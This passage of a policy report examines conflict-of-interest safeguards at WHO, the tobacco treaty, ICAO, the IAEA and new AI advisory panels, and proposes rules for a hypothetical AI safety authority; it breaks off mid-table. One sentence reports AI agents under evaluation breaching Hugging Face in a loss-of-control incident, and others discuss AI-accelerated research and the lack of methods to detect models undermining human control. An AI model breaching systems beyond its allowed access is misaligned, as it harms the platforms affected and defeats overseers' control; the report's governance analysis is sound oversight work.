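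Khalil's figures suggest that companies were a minority of the IAEA's partners. The agency concluded about 150 agreements between 1995 and 2005, and a quarter were with private sector entities, a category that included universities. The largest private offer in the paper came from a charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which pledged US$50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel if others contributed US$100 million by September 2009. Governments and the European Union met the target. The charity had no fuel to sell, but its offer helped put an expensive project on the agency's agenda, much as the Gates Foundation's grants have shaped WHO's.

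The IAEA has since made it easier for companies to contribute. In June 2021 it launched the "Nuclear Saves" programme, which seeks their support for development projects. Its *"Nuclear Saves" Partnerships* page lists four partners: the reactor maker Westinghouse, the uranium enrichment company Urenco, a US trade group called the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the World Nuclear Association. The association supports one part of the IAEA's work while observing the committee that reviews and approves draft transport safety standards.

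The programme pays for work that has little to do with reactor standards, such as cancer treatment and disease control. But it also covers the "transition to clean energy", in which a company that sells reactors has a direct commercial interest. Grossi told potential partners that spreading the benefits of nuclear science "helps build trust in the nuclear sector". WHO's framework treats a partner's wish to improve its image as a risk, while the IAEA promotes greater trust in the partner's industry as a reason to join.

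The IAEA is likely to want more partners. According to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, its regular budget is not growing despite rising demand for its services, some activities have no regular funding, and it will keep working on partnerships and fundraising. Governments still dominate some of its funds. For example, the IAEA's *Contributions* page lists 48 member states that have contributed to the fund for protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage.

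### What the reviews can catch

The IAEA relies heavily on repeated review by governments. Suppose a company is developing a small reactor without a backup cooling system, and the agency begins a guide that would recommend one for every reactor. A technical officer writes a proposal, which the relevant committees must approve. The committees review the draft before it goes to member states for comment and again before publication. The Commission on Safety Standards then decides whether the guide is suitable for the Director General to issue. The Board of Governors must also approve more fundamental documents, such as the Safety Requirements.

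The company could object through its trade association, which could speak as an observer, or through one of its engineers, who could accompany the national representative as an expert. It could also send its objections to its own government. Committee members are supposed to coordinate input from "national stakeholders", which would normally include the company, so the government might pass on the objections as its own. Other countries would then see a national comment and might not know that a company had written it.

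These reviews are good at exposing an interest that only one country has. If a draft favoured French reactors, countries whose companies sell a different design would probably complain. But the reviews are less likely to catch an interest that most nuclear countries share, such as keeping new reactors cheap. In some countries the commercial interest is also a national one, because the state owns the reactor builder, as Russia owns Rosatom. The Statute adds to the problem by reserving Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which often have large nuclear industries to protect.

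Two features limit commercial influence. The committees are open to every member state, so a country without nuclear power, such as Austria, can argue for stricter standards to protect itself from accidents across the border. Members of the Commission must hold responsibilities in a national regulator, which should keep reactor makers' employees out of those seats. But each Commission member may bring a technical adviser, and the Commission's terms do not restrict who employs the adviser. The committees' terms also do not require their members to be regulators.

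Some nominees will also face conflict-of-interest rules at home. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, bars many of its employees from owning shares in nuclear companies. Such rules also protect the IAEA, but the protection is only as good as each government's rules. The agency does not ask governments, in its terms of reference, to show that they have checked their nominees.

The IAEA may soon reduce the number of reviews of draft standards. Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, describes support within the standards process for replacing two stages of document review with one, combining approvals, and shortening the review period. These changes would help standards keep up with new reactor designs, but they would also give a country with few nuclear specialists less chance to notice that a draft favors the industry too much.

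### The four systems side by side

A body marked "no public rule found" in the table below may still have a rule that is unpublished or hard to find.

| Safeguard | WHO | Tobacco treaty | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation screening | Checks the organisation and the project; bans tobacco and arms | Rejects observers with tobacco funding or ties | Requires due diligence, but staff lack clear criteria | Considers observers case by case; no public criteria found |
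| Expert declarations | Required from all independent advisers | Required from observers, visitors and elected officers; optional for government delegates | Required from some staff; no public rule found for panels | Required from some staff; no public rule found for standards committees |
| Publication | Publishes a register of partners and summaries of experts' relevant interests | Publishes rejected applicants' names and records of plenary debates | Publishes commissioners' names but not their employers; keeps many environmental papers secret | Publishes committee membership and meeting reports, but no declarations found |
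| Recusal | Can keep an adviser out of a discussion or decision | Relies mainly on keeping the industry out altogether | No public rule found for panels | No public rule found for standards committees |
| Limits on money | Bans company money for normative work | Bars observers that have accepted tobacco money | Forbids fundraising that risks undue influence on standards | Requires gifts to fit the Statute and existing work, whatever the donor's interest |
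| Limits on secondments | Bans them from companies | Advises governments to keep industry employees off policy bodies | Uses staff on loan; no public ban on company staff found | Allows secondments; no public ban on company staff found |
| Delegation rules | Leaves the choice to governments | Advises against industry employees; governments must state that they have observed Article 5.3 | Leaves the choice to governments and does not learn who employs delegates | Lets governments nominate members; the Commission's must be regulators |
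| Enforcement | Can warn a partner, return its money or end the partnership | Can refuse entry to observers and visitors, but has little hold over governments | Reviews staff disclosures; no public penalty found for panel members | Can discipline staff; no public penalty found for committee members |

The differences between the four systems depend largely on how much each body needs the industry's knowledge and whether the industry could survive if the body achieved its aims. The tobacco treaty is the clearest case. If it succeeded completely, cigarette companies would lose their main business, and governments can learn most of what they need to know about smoking without the companies' advice.

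The industries WHO deals with differ widely in how much it needs their information and how far their commercial interests conflict with its goals. It needs vaccine makers' data, and a vaccine maker can do well while WHO succeeds. An alcohol company may also have useful information, but it would lose sales if people drank less. A single rule for both would be either too strict or too lax, so WHO assesses most companies case by case and sets firmer limits around its normative work.

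ICAO and the IAEA need their industries to exist, because international flights need airlines and the IAEA's Statute requires it to expand the use of nuclear energy. The companies that build and run aircraft and reactors also know things about them that few outsiders do. These companies have good reason to prevent accidents, which can destroy a company as well as kill people. But a company pays for every extra safety system, while other people suffer much of the harm from an accident, so it may still want a weaker standard than the public would.

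This explains why ICAO and the IAEA let companies take part, but not why their rules for experts are so much harder to find than WHO's. A body can depend heavily on an industry's evidence and still be strict about the people who judge it. The European Medicines Agency, for example, depends on drug companies for most of the evidence on a new medicine, and its success does not threaten their survival. It still publishes its experts' declarations of interests and keeps drug company shareholders out of its scientific work.

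Past scandals probably account for some of the difference. WHO had to explain its links to industry after the tobacco files and again after the swine flu pandemic, when critics could point to particular advisers and payments. Complaints about ICAO and the IAEA have more often concerned the influence of a whole industry, so those two agencies face less pressure to publish individual engineers' consulting fees.

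Both agencies also rely on specialists whom governments nominate, and may assume those governments have already checked for conflicts of interest. That assumption is weakest where a government owns the airline or the reactor builder, because its nominee could pass every check at home and still work for an employer that gains from a weaker standard.

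## What conflict-of-interest rules international AI bodies have now

Governments have not created an AI safety agency comparable to ICAO or the IAEA. Three expert groups assess AI's risks for them but do not write rules: a United Nations scientific panel, a panel that helps the European Union enforce its AI law, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report.

The damage a conflict of interest can do depends on the group's job. The UN panel and the Safety Report only assess evidence. A biased author could mislead many governments at once, but those governments would still decide what to do and could seek other advice first. The EU's panel advises a regulator, so a biased member could affect a decision about one company's model. Even a summary of research is risky if its readers cannot check it, and according to the UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific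 Panel on AI* (2026), most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

### The UN panel's duty to disclose

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military uses of AI. They present an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. They can also publish shorter briefs at any time.

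Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires candidates to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" with their nominations. Members must keep disclosing conflicts after their appointment. These can include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. This covers more than the climate panel's policy, which counts only a direct and material gain.

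But the resolution does not specify who should assess the disclosures or what should happen if a conflict is serious, and it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. A member could declare a large shareholding in an AI company and then help write about that company's products without breaking paragraph 2.

The gap resulted partly from a political compromise. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed anything that might give governments influence over it. The resolution therefore left the panel's own leaders to write its procedures. At the climate panel, member governments decide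 the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN's approach protects the experts from governments, but it lets people who have interests to declare write the rules on conflicts of interest.

### Company employees on the UN panel

The UN accepted applications to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for five weeks in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The telecommunications agency ITU, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. After the review, he recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly.

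The resolution bars UN employees from the panel but has no similar bar on employees of AI companies. It allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The affiliation limit prevents one company from filling the panel, but it would still allow ten companies to hold two seats each.

Oweke counted four members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, and an executive at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI models. Other members have founded technology companies. The page has a biography of a few sentences for each member, with no information about shareholdings or research grants.

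The conflict varies from job to job. The Microsoft employee leads a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments, charities and universities. The Meta employee directs research on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, which is much closer to what the panel assesses. Both depend on employers that could lose money if governments regulated AI more strictly. The European Medicines Agency would bar someone in an equivalent job at a drug company from all the agency's scientific work.

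There is a reasonable case for including company employees on the panel. Much of the newest work on AI happens inside companies, and their employees may notice when an outsider has misunderstood how a model works. Four or five people cannot outvote the other 35, but they can still shape the wording of a report, so the panel's procedures matter more than how many company employees it has.

The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that it was also concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

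Ukraine abstained and raised a conflict of interest. Its representative said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's page lists a narrower job, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but that employer still has a stake in AI policy. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so a government could not reject one nominee alone.

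The United Kingdom supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing them would have shown outsiders how much influence one member could have, though not what interests any member had.

### Who pays and who helps with the drafting

The resolution encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions to the panel, as long as the contributions are made public. It does not exclude AI developers, so OpenAI could pay for the panel's meetings if the UN disclosed the gift. WHO, by contrast, bans company money for normative work.

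The panel's first report lists no AI company among its donors. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by eBay's founder, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. In June 2026 the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, asked governments for more money for in-person meetings. A panel that depends on donations will find it harder to refuse one from an AI developer, and the resolution contains no rule it could cite when refusing.

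The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists support staff from several UN bodies and none on loan from a company. The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat and also handles its fundraising. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. To protect the panel's independence, they answer to the panel on the content of its reports and to the university only for administration. But the resolution does not forbid companies from lending staff, and the donors gave help in kind as well as money. At some UN bodies, help in kind includes staff.

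### The Umeå critique

A week after the panel's first report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pointed out that the report named its donors but not how much each gave, how much of it was in kind, or whether there were conditions. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests. They called for a standing committee with rules on recusal, arguing that disclosure alone would not be enough.

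Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of capture. They also disclosed their own ties more fully than the panel had. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the critique had received money from the Omidyar Network.

The researchers were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. This worry seems weaker than the others, because the panel's FAQ says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the first report says the panel had full discretion over the content.

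The researchers also noticed that the report gave most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, and a research agenda is not usually a conflict of interest. But they were right that readers need to know how the panel chose its priorities, since otherwise readers cannot tell whether those priorities reflect considered judgement or the preferences of the people who happened to take part.

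The hardest criticism to address is about evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues argued that it then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Berman calls this problem information capture, and declarations of interest cannot solve it if nobody outside the companies can run the tests. The panel could at least explain how it took the source of the evidence into account, as the critics asked.

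The first report cites Meta's paper on its LLaMA models and an announcement of Sberbank's GigaChat, and each company employs a panel member. A report on AI could hardly ignore such models, and citing them is not a sign of bias. A recusal rule would settle whether those two members should help write the passages about their employers' models.

### How the panel says it manages conflicts

The panel's leaders had answered some of these questions before the critique appeared. At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, and how it kept those companies out of its internal discussions.

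Maria Ressa, a journalist and the other co-chair, listed several safeguards. Members disclose their conflicts continually and have confidentiality arrangements. The people who support them have limited roles, and the panel strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. Members discuss concerns about undue influence openly among themselves.

These safeguards should make it harder for a company's lobbyists to reach the panel, but they do much less to constrain an employee who is already a member. Bengio told the same meeting that members had ranked and chosen their own working groups, and that everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. This helps members check each other's work, but it also gives a company's employee access to every draft, so the panel relies on that employee not to share the contents with colleagues at the company. Neither co-chair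 mentioned a rule requiring a member to leave a discussion.

The panel's way of reaching agreement offers some protection. Any member could have refused to approve the final report and had the disagreement noted in it, though none did. Nobody could have vetoed it, so a company employee acting alone could not have blocked an unwelcome finding. Softening one would have been easier, because 40 people were looking for wording they could all accept. Ressa told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

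Conflicts of interest became more pressing in September, when the panel assessed a particular company's failure. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), covered the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. A general report on AI affects the whole industry, but a brief about OpenAI could also help its competitors. Panel members employed by Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, could therefore have had a reason to favour a harsh brief, while those employed by Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, could have had a reason to favour a mild one.

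The brief does not seem to favour the industry. It found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and it raised a more serious concern about current training methods, which other developers also use. But on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times investigated the panel's links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution gives little help in judging such links because it does not say how close a tie must be to matter.

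### The EU panel and the regulator it advises

The EU's scientific panel has more direct influence. It advises the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on carrying out and enforcing the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The panel can warn the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. The Commission can then decide that the model presents "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for its developer. A biased expert could therefore help one company avoid those duties or help subject a rival to them.

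Article 68 of the Act sets stricter conditions than the UN resolution. Experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they may not take instructions from anyone. Each expert must complete a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta could not meet the independence condition while they kept those jobs.

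Less direct ties are harder to judge. Suppose a professor has never worked for an AI company, but a developer gives the professor's laboratory US$200,000 of free computing time each year, without which it could not run large experiments. The professor may feel free to criticise the developer, but might hesitate to recommend that the Commission investigate it. The requirement of independence "from any provider" could reasonably exclude this professor. But if it excluded everyone with any industry support, the Commission might struggle to find enough people who understand large models.

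The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics to gain indirect influence over regulators. In its view, the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest on the panel in these conditions and should avoid even the appearance of one. It also warns that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as happened in a case about medicines.

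The legal argument is persuasive because it gives the Commission a self-interested reason to be strict. A developer that lost a case on its merits could still win by showing that one adviser had worked for a competitor. ICCL's claim that managing conflicts would be impossible is stronger than it needs to be. The European Medicines Agency manages them in a field that also has a lot of industry money, although it has had far longer to find independent experts and its field has many more of them.

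The AI Office also has a mild conflict of interest of its own. Like WHO's departments, it wants good technical advice and has to decide whether the people offering it are independent enough. Public declarations are a useful check on the office because a company or campaign group can use them to challenge an expert it has accepted.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. The team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

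The original rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contain only one principle on conflicts of interest, which is that reports should be transparent about their sources and "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The rules do not explain what contributors must declare, who reads the declarations or when someone should step aside. They require the team to publish the names of each report's writers and advisers, so readers can at least look up where they work.

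The chair has the final say on the report's scope, authors and wording. An advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and the UN comments on drafts. A government could nominate a company employee, since the rules don't limit whom it can nominate. But the chair can overrule any nominee, who may then have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix. Readers could therefore see an objection made on a company's behalf only if the chair rejected it.

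The 2024 rules have no procedure for comments from AI companies. They don't require the team to invite comments or limit how it uses them. Companies have good reason to comment, because they can correct factual errors about their own models. If the team published each comment with its reply, readers could see whether a company had corrected a mistake or persuaded the team to drop a finding.

This system depends heavily on the chair, but the rules do not specify who judges the chair's own interests. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of the evidence. This is not improper, since few people know the research better than he does. But governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, because the reports share a leader and some evidence.

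### Which routes are still open

The five routes that companies use to reach intergovernmental bodies look somewhat different here, because experts and not national delegations write the reports.

| Route | UN panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through governments | Open: governments can nominate company employees | Largely closed for experts: they must be independent of AI providers | Open: governments choose their own advisers |
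| As observers or outside contributors | Partly open: the panel can consult outside experts informally | The independence rule covers the panel's experts, not outside contributors | Open: no rule on company comments |
| As expert members | Open, but members must disclose their interests | Closed to companies' employees; unclear for researchers with company funding | Open, but reports should be transparent about contributors' interests |
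| By giving money | Open if the gift is public | Not covered by the experts' independence rule | No rule |
| By lending staff | No rule in the resolution | Not covered by the experts' independence rule | No rule |

Companies can donate to the UN panel, but none is among its named donors. Company employees already have seats on the panel as experts.

Companies can also try to influence the governments that read the experts' reports, after the experts have finished. They can do this at the UN's Global Dialogue, which the resolution opens to "all relevant stakeholders". The resolution does not require government delegates to disclose their employers, so an AI company's employee could attend as part of a country's delegation, as food company employees do at Codex.

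For now, companies have little to gain from this, because the Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and cannot regulate anyone. That could change in 2027, when the Dialogue's co-chairs are due to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue in its 2027–2028 session and could then add the rules on publication and recusal it left out in 2025.

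## Which safeguards an AI safety rule-setter could adopt

The UN panel, the EU's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report advise governments but don't write international rules. If governments created a body to write them, they would have to decide how closely it could work with AI developers. The tobacco treaty excludes the tobacco industry, whereas ICAO lets industry bodies nominate people to draft its standards. The choice depends mainly on whether people can use the product safely, whether the regulator needs the companies' knowledge, and whether the companies control the evidence.

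### Cigarettes, aircraft and AI models

| | Cigarettes | Aircraft | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people use the product safely? | No | Yes, and regulators know how to check | Yes for many purposes, but nobody can yet guarantee it for the most capable systems |
| Does the regulator need the companies' knowledge? | Very little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Do the companies control the evidence? | They hid much of it, but independent scientists can study smoking | Partly: manufacturers hold test data, but governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes | Largely: developers decide who sees unreleased models and internal data |

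The tobacco treaty rests on the premise that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. That premise does not fit AI developers in general. Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intends, but a hospital can use an AI model to summarise research without hurting anyone, and the developer could still make money under strict safety rules.

But the comparison with aircraft is too generous to AI, because engineers know how to build an airliner that behaves as they intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that an AI model consistently behaves as intended.

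The answer also depends on the rule. A developer can pass the cost of a safety test on to its customers. A ban on systems above a certain capability could end its main line of research, leaving it in much the same position as a cigarette maker facing a smoking ban. Some developers support limits anyway. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. This support doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company may prefer a limit that hurts its rivals more. For example, the makers of patented medicines helped write demanding standards that ended up burdening generic manufacturers.

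A rule-setter would need developers' knowledge about as much as ICAO needs manufacturers'. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see how it behaved in training or how its developer uses it internally unless the developer lets them.

### Who controls the evidence

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

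METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

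Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than the tobacco companies had, since publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the problem METR was studying. But White also called the information "highly commercially sensitive". Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to redact it, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

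After the British committee asked about the redactions, White refused on 4 December to give it the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but also endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. An international body would have no subpoena power unless its member states passed laws to back it.

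People who see only a developer's public account can miss a lot. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but didn't show how close it was to two. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

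Developers do not always use their power to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but redacted nothing. Still, the heaviest redactions concerned the speed of AI research, which is the evidence a body writing a limit on self-improvement would need most.

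Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, the public needs to see the evidence as well as the experts' conclusions.

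As a partial remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that governments require companies to share what evaluators need. It also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. A rule-setter could adopt both measures and decide for itself what to keep out of its public reports. It would then have to list the kinds of evidence it had left out, as METR did.

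An AI rule-setter would depend on developers much as an aviation regulator depends on airlines and aircraft makers, but AI developers have more control over the evidence. A firewall like the one used against tobacco companies would cut the rule-setter off from much of the information it needs. ICAO's approach would let developers' employees draft rules that few outsiders could check. It would be better to require developers to supply evidence but bar them from drafting the rules.

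### Rules for organisations and their money

Britain has proposed an international agreement that could lead to such rules. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. Under the compact, developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage risks. The announcement does not explain what would make an expert independent. It also calls for companies to work with AISI on new standards, but does not specify whether they would help draft them.

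Suppose governments went further and created an International AI Safety Authority to set the tests a model must pass before a developer could use or sell it.

The Authority would start by screening organisations. WHO can treat a charity as a company if companies influence it strongly enough, but it sets no percentage. The Authority could set a threshold and treat any institute that gets more than 20% of its income from developers as a developer. It would judge institutes below the threshold case by case. The 20% figure is arbitrary, but a fixed threshold would stop two assessors from reaching opposite conclusions about an institute that gets 70% of its income from developers. Free computing from developers should count as income at its market price, because an institute can depend on it as much as on cash.

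This screening would keep some good laboratories out of drafting, though they could still submit evidence. A developer could try to evade it by donating through a foundation or splitting one grant among several donors. The Authority should therefore ask for audited accounts that trace money to its original source, and suspend any institute that hides a donor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the rules on disclosing industry funding in technology research lenient, so the Authority could not rely on the funding disclosures researchers already publish.

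An evaluator cannot test a private model unless the developer provides access, so access used only for testing should not count towards the 20%. METR's free use of Anthropic's models would be a borderline case, because METR used them mostly to analyse data.

Developers would speak at hearings but would have no seats in the drafting group, as at WHO. They would present test results, answer questions and comment in writing on a published draft, and the drafters would publish their replies. This would take longer than having an engineer in the drafting group, and the drafters might write a test that no laboratory could run. A few weeks for technical corrections should catch most such mistakes. Developers could get round the rule by writing a proposal and persuading a government to submit it. The Authority could ask governments to state who wrote each proposal, but would struggle to prove an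 answer false. It could enforce the hearing rule more easily, because it would control who attends drafting meetings.

The Authority could ban developers from funding its rule-writing, as WHO already bans companies from funding its normative work. Governments would have to pay instead. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least US$1 billion in the field over five years, so private evaluators could easily become much richer than the Authority.

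The Authority could charge every large developer a compulsory fee, set by a published formula and paid into a common fund. A fee gives a company less influence than a gift, because the company cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome decision or choose what it pays for. Tucker and colleagues similarly proposed that the UN panel be funded by pooled contributions instead of earmarked national donations. They also wanted a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is housed in a UN office with its own policy aims.

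Developers might still give through a separate charity, as companies do through the WHO Foundation, or through their founders' private foundations. The funding ban should cover both. The Authority would publish every donor and amount, and return any gift that broke the rule.

Developers also could not lend staff to the Authority. WHO bans secondments from companies, but someone can leave a company, join a university and arrive on loan from there. The Authority should therefore also refuse anyone who has a right to return to a developer or who would lose unvested shares by staying away. It could check by asking for the person's last employment contract. The Authority would lose some up-to-date engineering knowledge and have to hire people itself. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has attracted leading technical specialists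 despite paying less than the private sector, so hiring looks feasible.

### Rules for experts and delegates

Every expert would publish a declaration of interest, as experts at the European Medicines Agency do. It would cover shares, options and unvested shares in any developer, as well as research grants and free computing. It would also cover job offers and talks about a job, since a researcher expecting an offer from OpenAI may be as reluctant to annoy the company as one who already works there. Anthropic, itself a developer, accepts part of this principle in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

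Some experts would refuse to publish their finances. The Authority could make disclosure more acceptable by publishing ranges instead of exact values, which would also suit private-company shares that have no market price. An expert could still leave out a holding or an informal promise of a job, and comparing the declaration with a CV would catch neither. The Authority could ask each developer to check a list of experts against the developer's own records of shareholders, grants and job candidates, and could refuse to hear developers that did not cooperate.

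The Authority could have a standing committee decide on recusals, as Tucker and colleagues proposed for the UN panel. At WHO, the department that wants an expert's advice usually makes this decision. A recused expert could still lobby colleagues outside meetings, so members should report such conversations. The minutes should record who left and when, and the Authority should repeat any vote in which a recused member took part.

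Recusal works badly when the conflict comes up all the time. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research funding agency ARIA, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter (House of Commons, 2026), because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. The Authority could set a limit in advance and replace anyone who would have to leave more than a quarter of a committee's discussions.

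Waiting periods would apply to people moving in either direction between the rule-setter and AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends them for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. The European Medicines Agency restricts former company employees for three years. That may be too long for AI, because an engineer's knowledge of the models would be out of date by then. Judging by METR's figures, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it previously made in about two.

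The Authority could require new members to have spent a year away from any developer and to sell any shares they own in one. Someone who still owns shares has more to gain from a weak rule than someone who used to work at the company. After leaving the Authority, members would wait another year before joining a developer. This restriction should cover paid advice as well as jobs, because a developer could otherwise hire them through a consultancy. The wait would discourage some applicants, especially younger ones. The Authority could enforce it by withholding part of members' pay until the year was over, and by refusing to hear a developer that hired a former member too soon.

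Government delegates would have to name their employer and whoever paid for their trip. Under the tobacco treaty, the closest precedent, governments are asked only for a general statement. The rule would cost almost nothing. The Authority could withhold a delegate's badge until the delegate completed a disclosure form, then publish the answers before the meeting. Governments would have to agree to the rule in the founding treaty, because a secretariat could not impose it on them later.

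A company could still brief a delegate who worked for a ministry, and the form would not reveal it. Delegates could also publish a list of their meetings with developers, but some governments would refuse, and a delegate who wanted to hide a meeting probably could.

### A committee of 20

Suppose the Authority asks 20 experts to draft a rule requiring outside tests before a developer's own staff can use a new model. Six own shares in developers, three others have research grants from developers, and the remaining 11 have no ties. Five of the 20 have built large models, and four of them own shares. Another four specialise in testing models, and of these, one owns shares and two have grants. The sixth shareholder is a lawyer, and the third grant holder is an economist.

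| Approach | Can speak | Can draft | Can vote | Builders and testers among the drafters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 builders, 4 testers |
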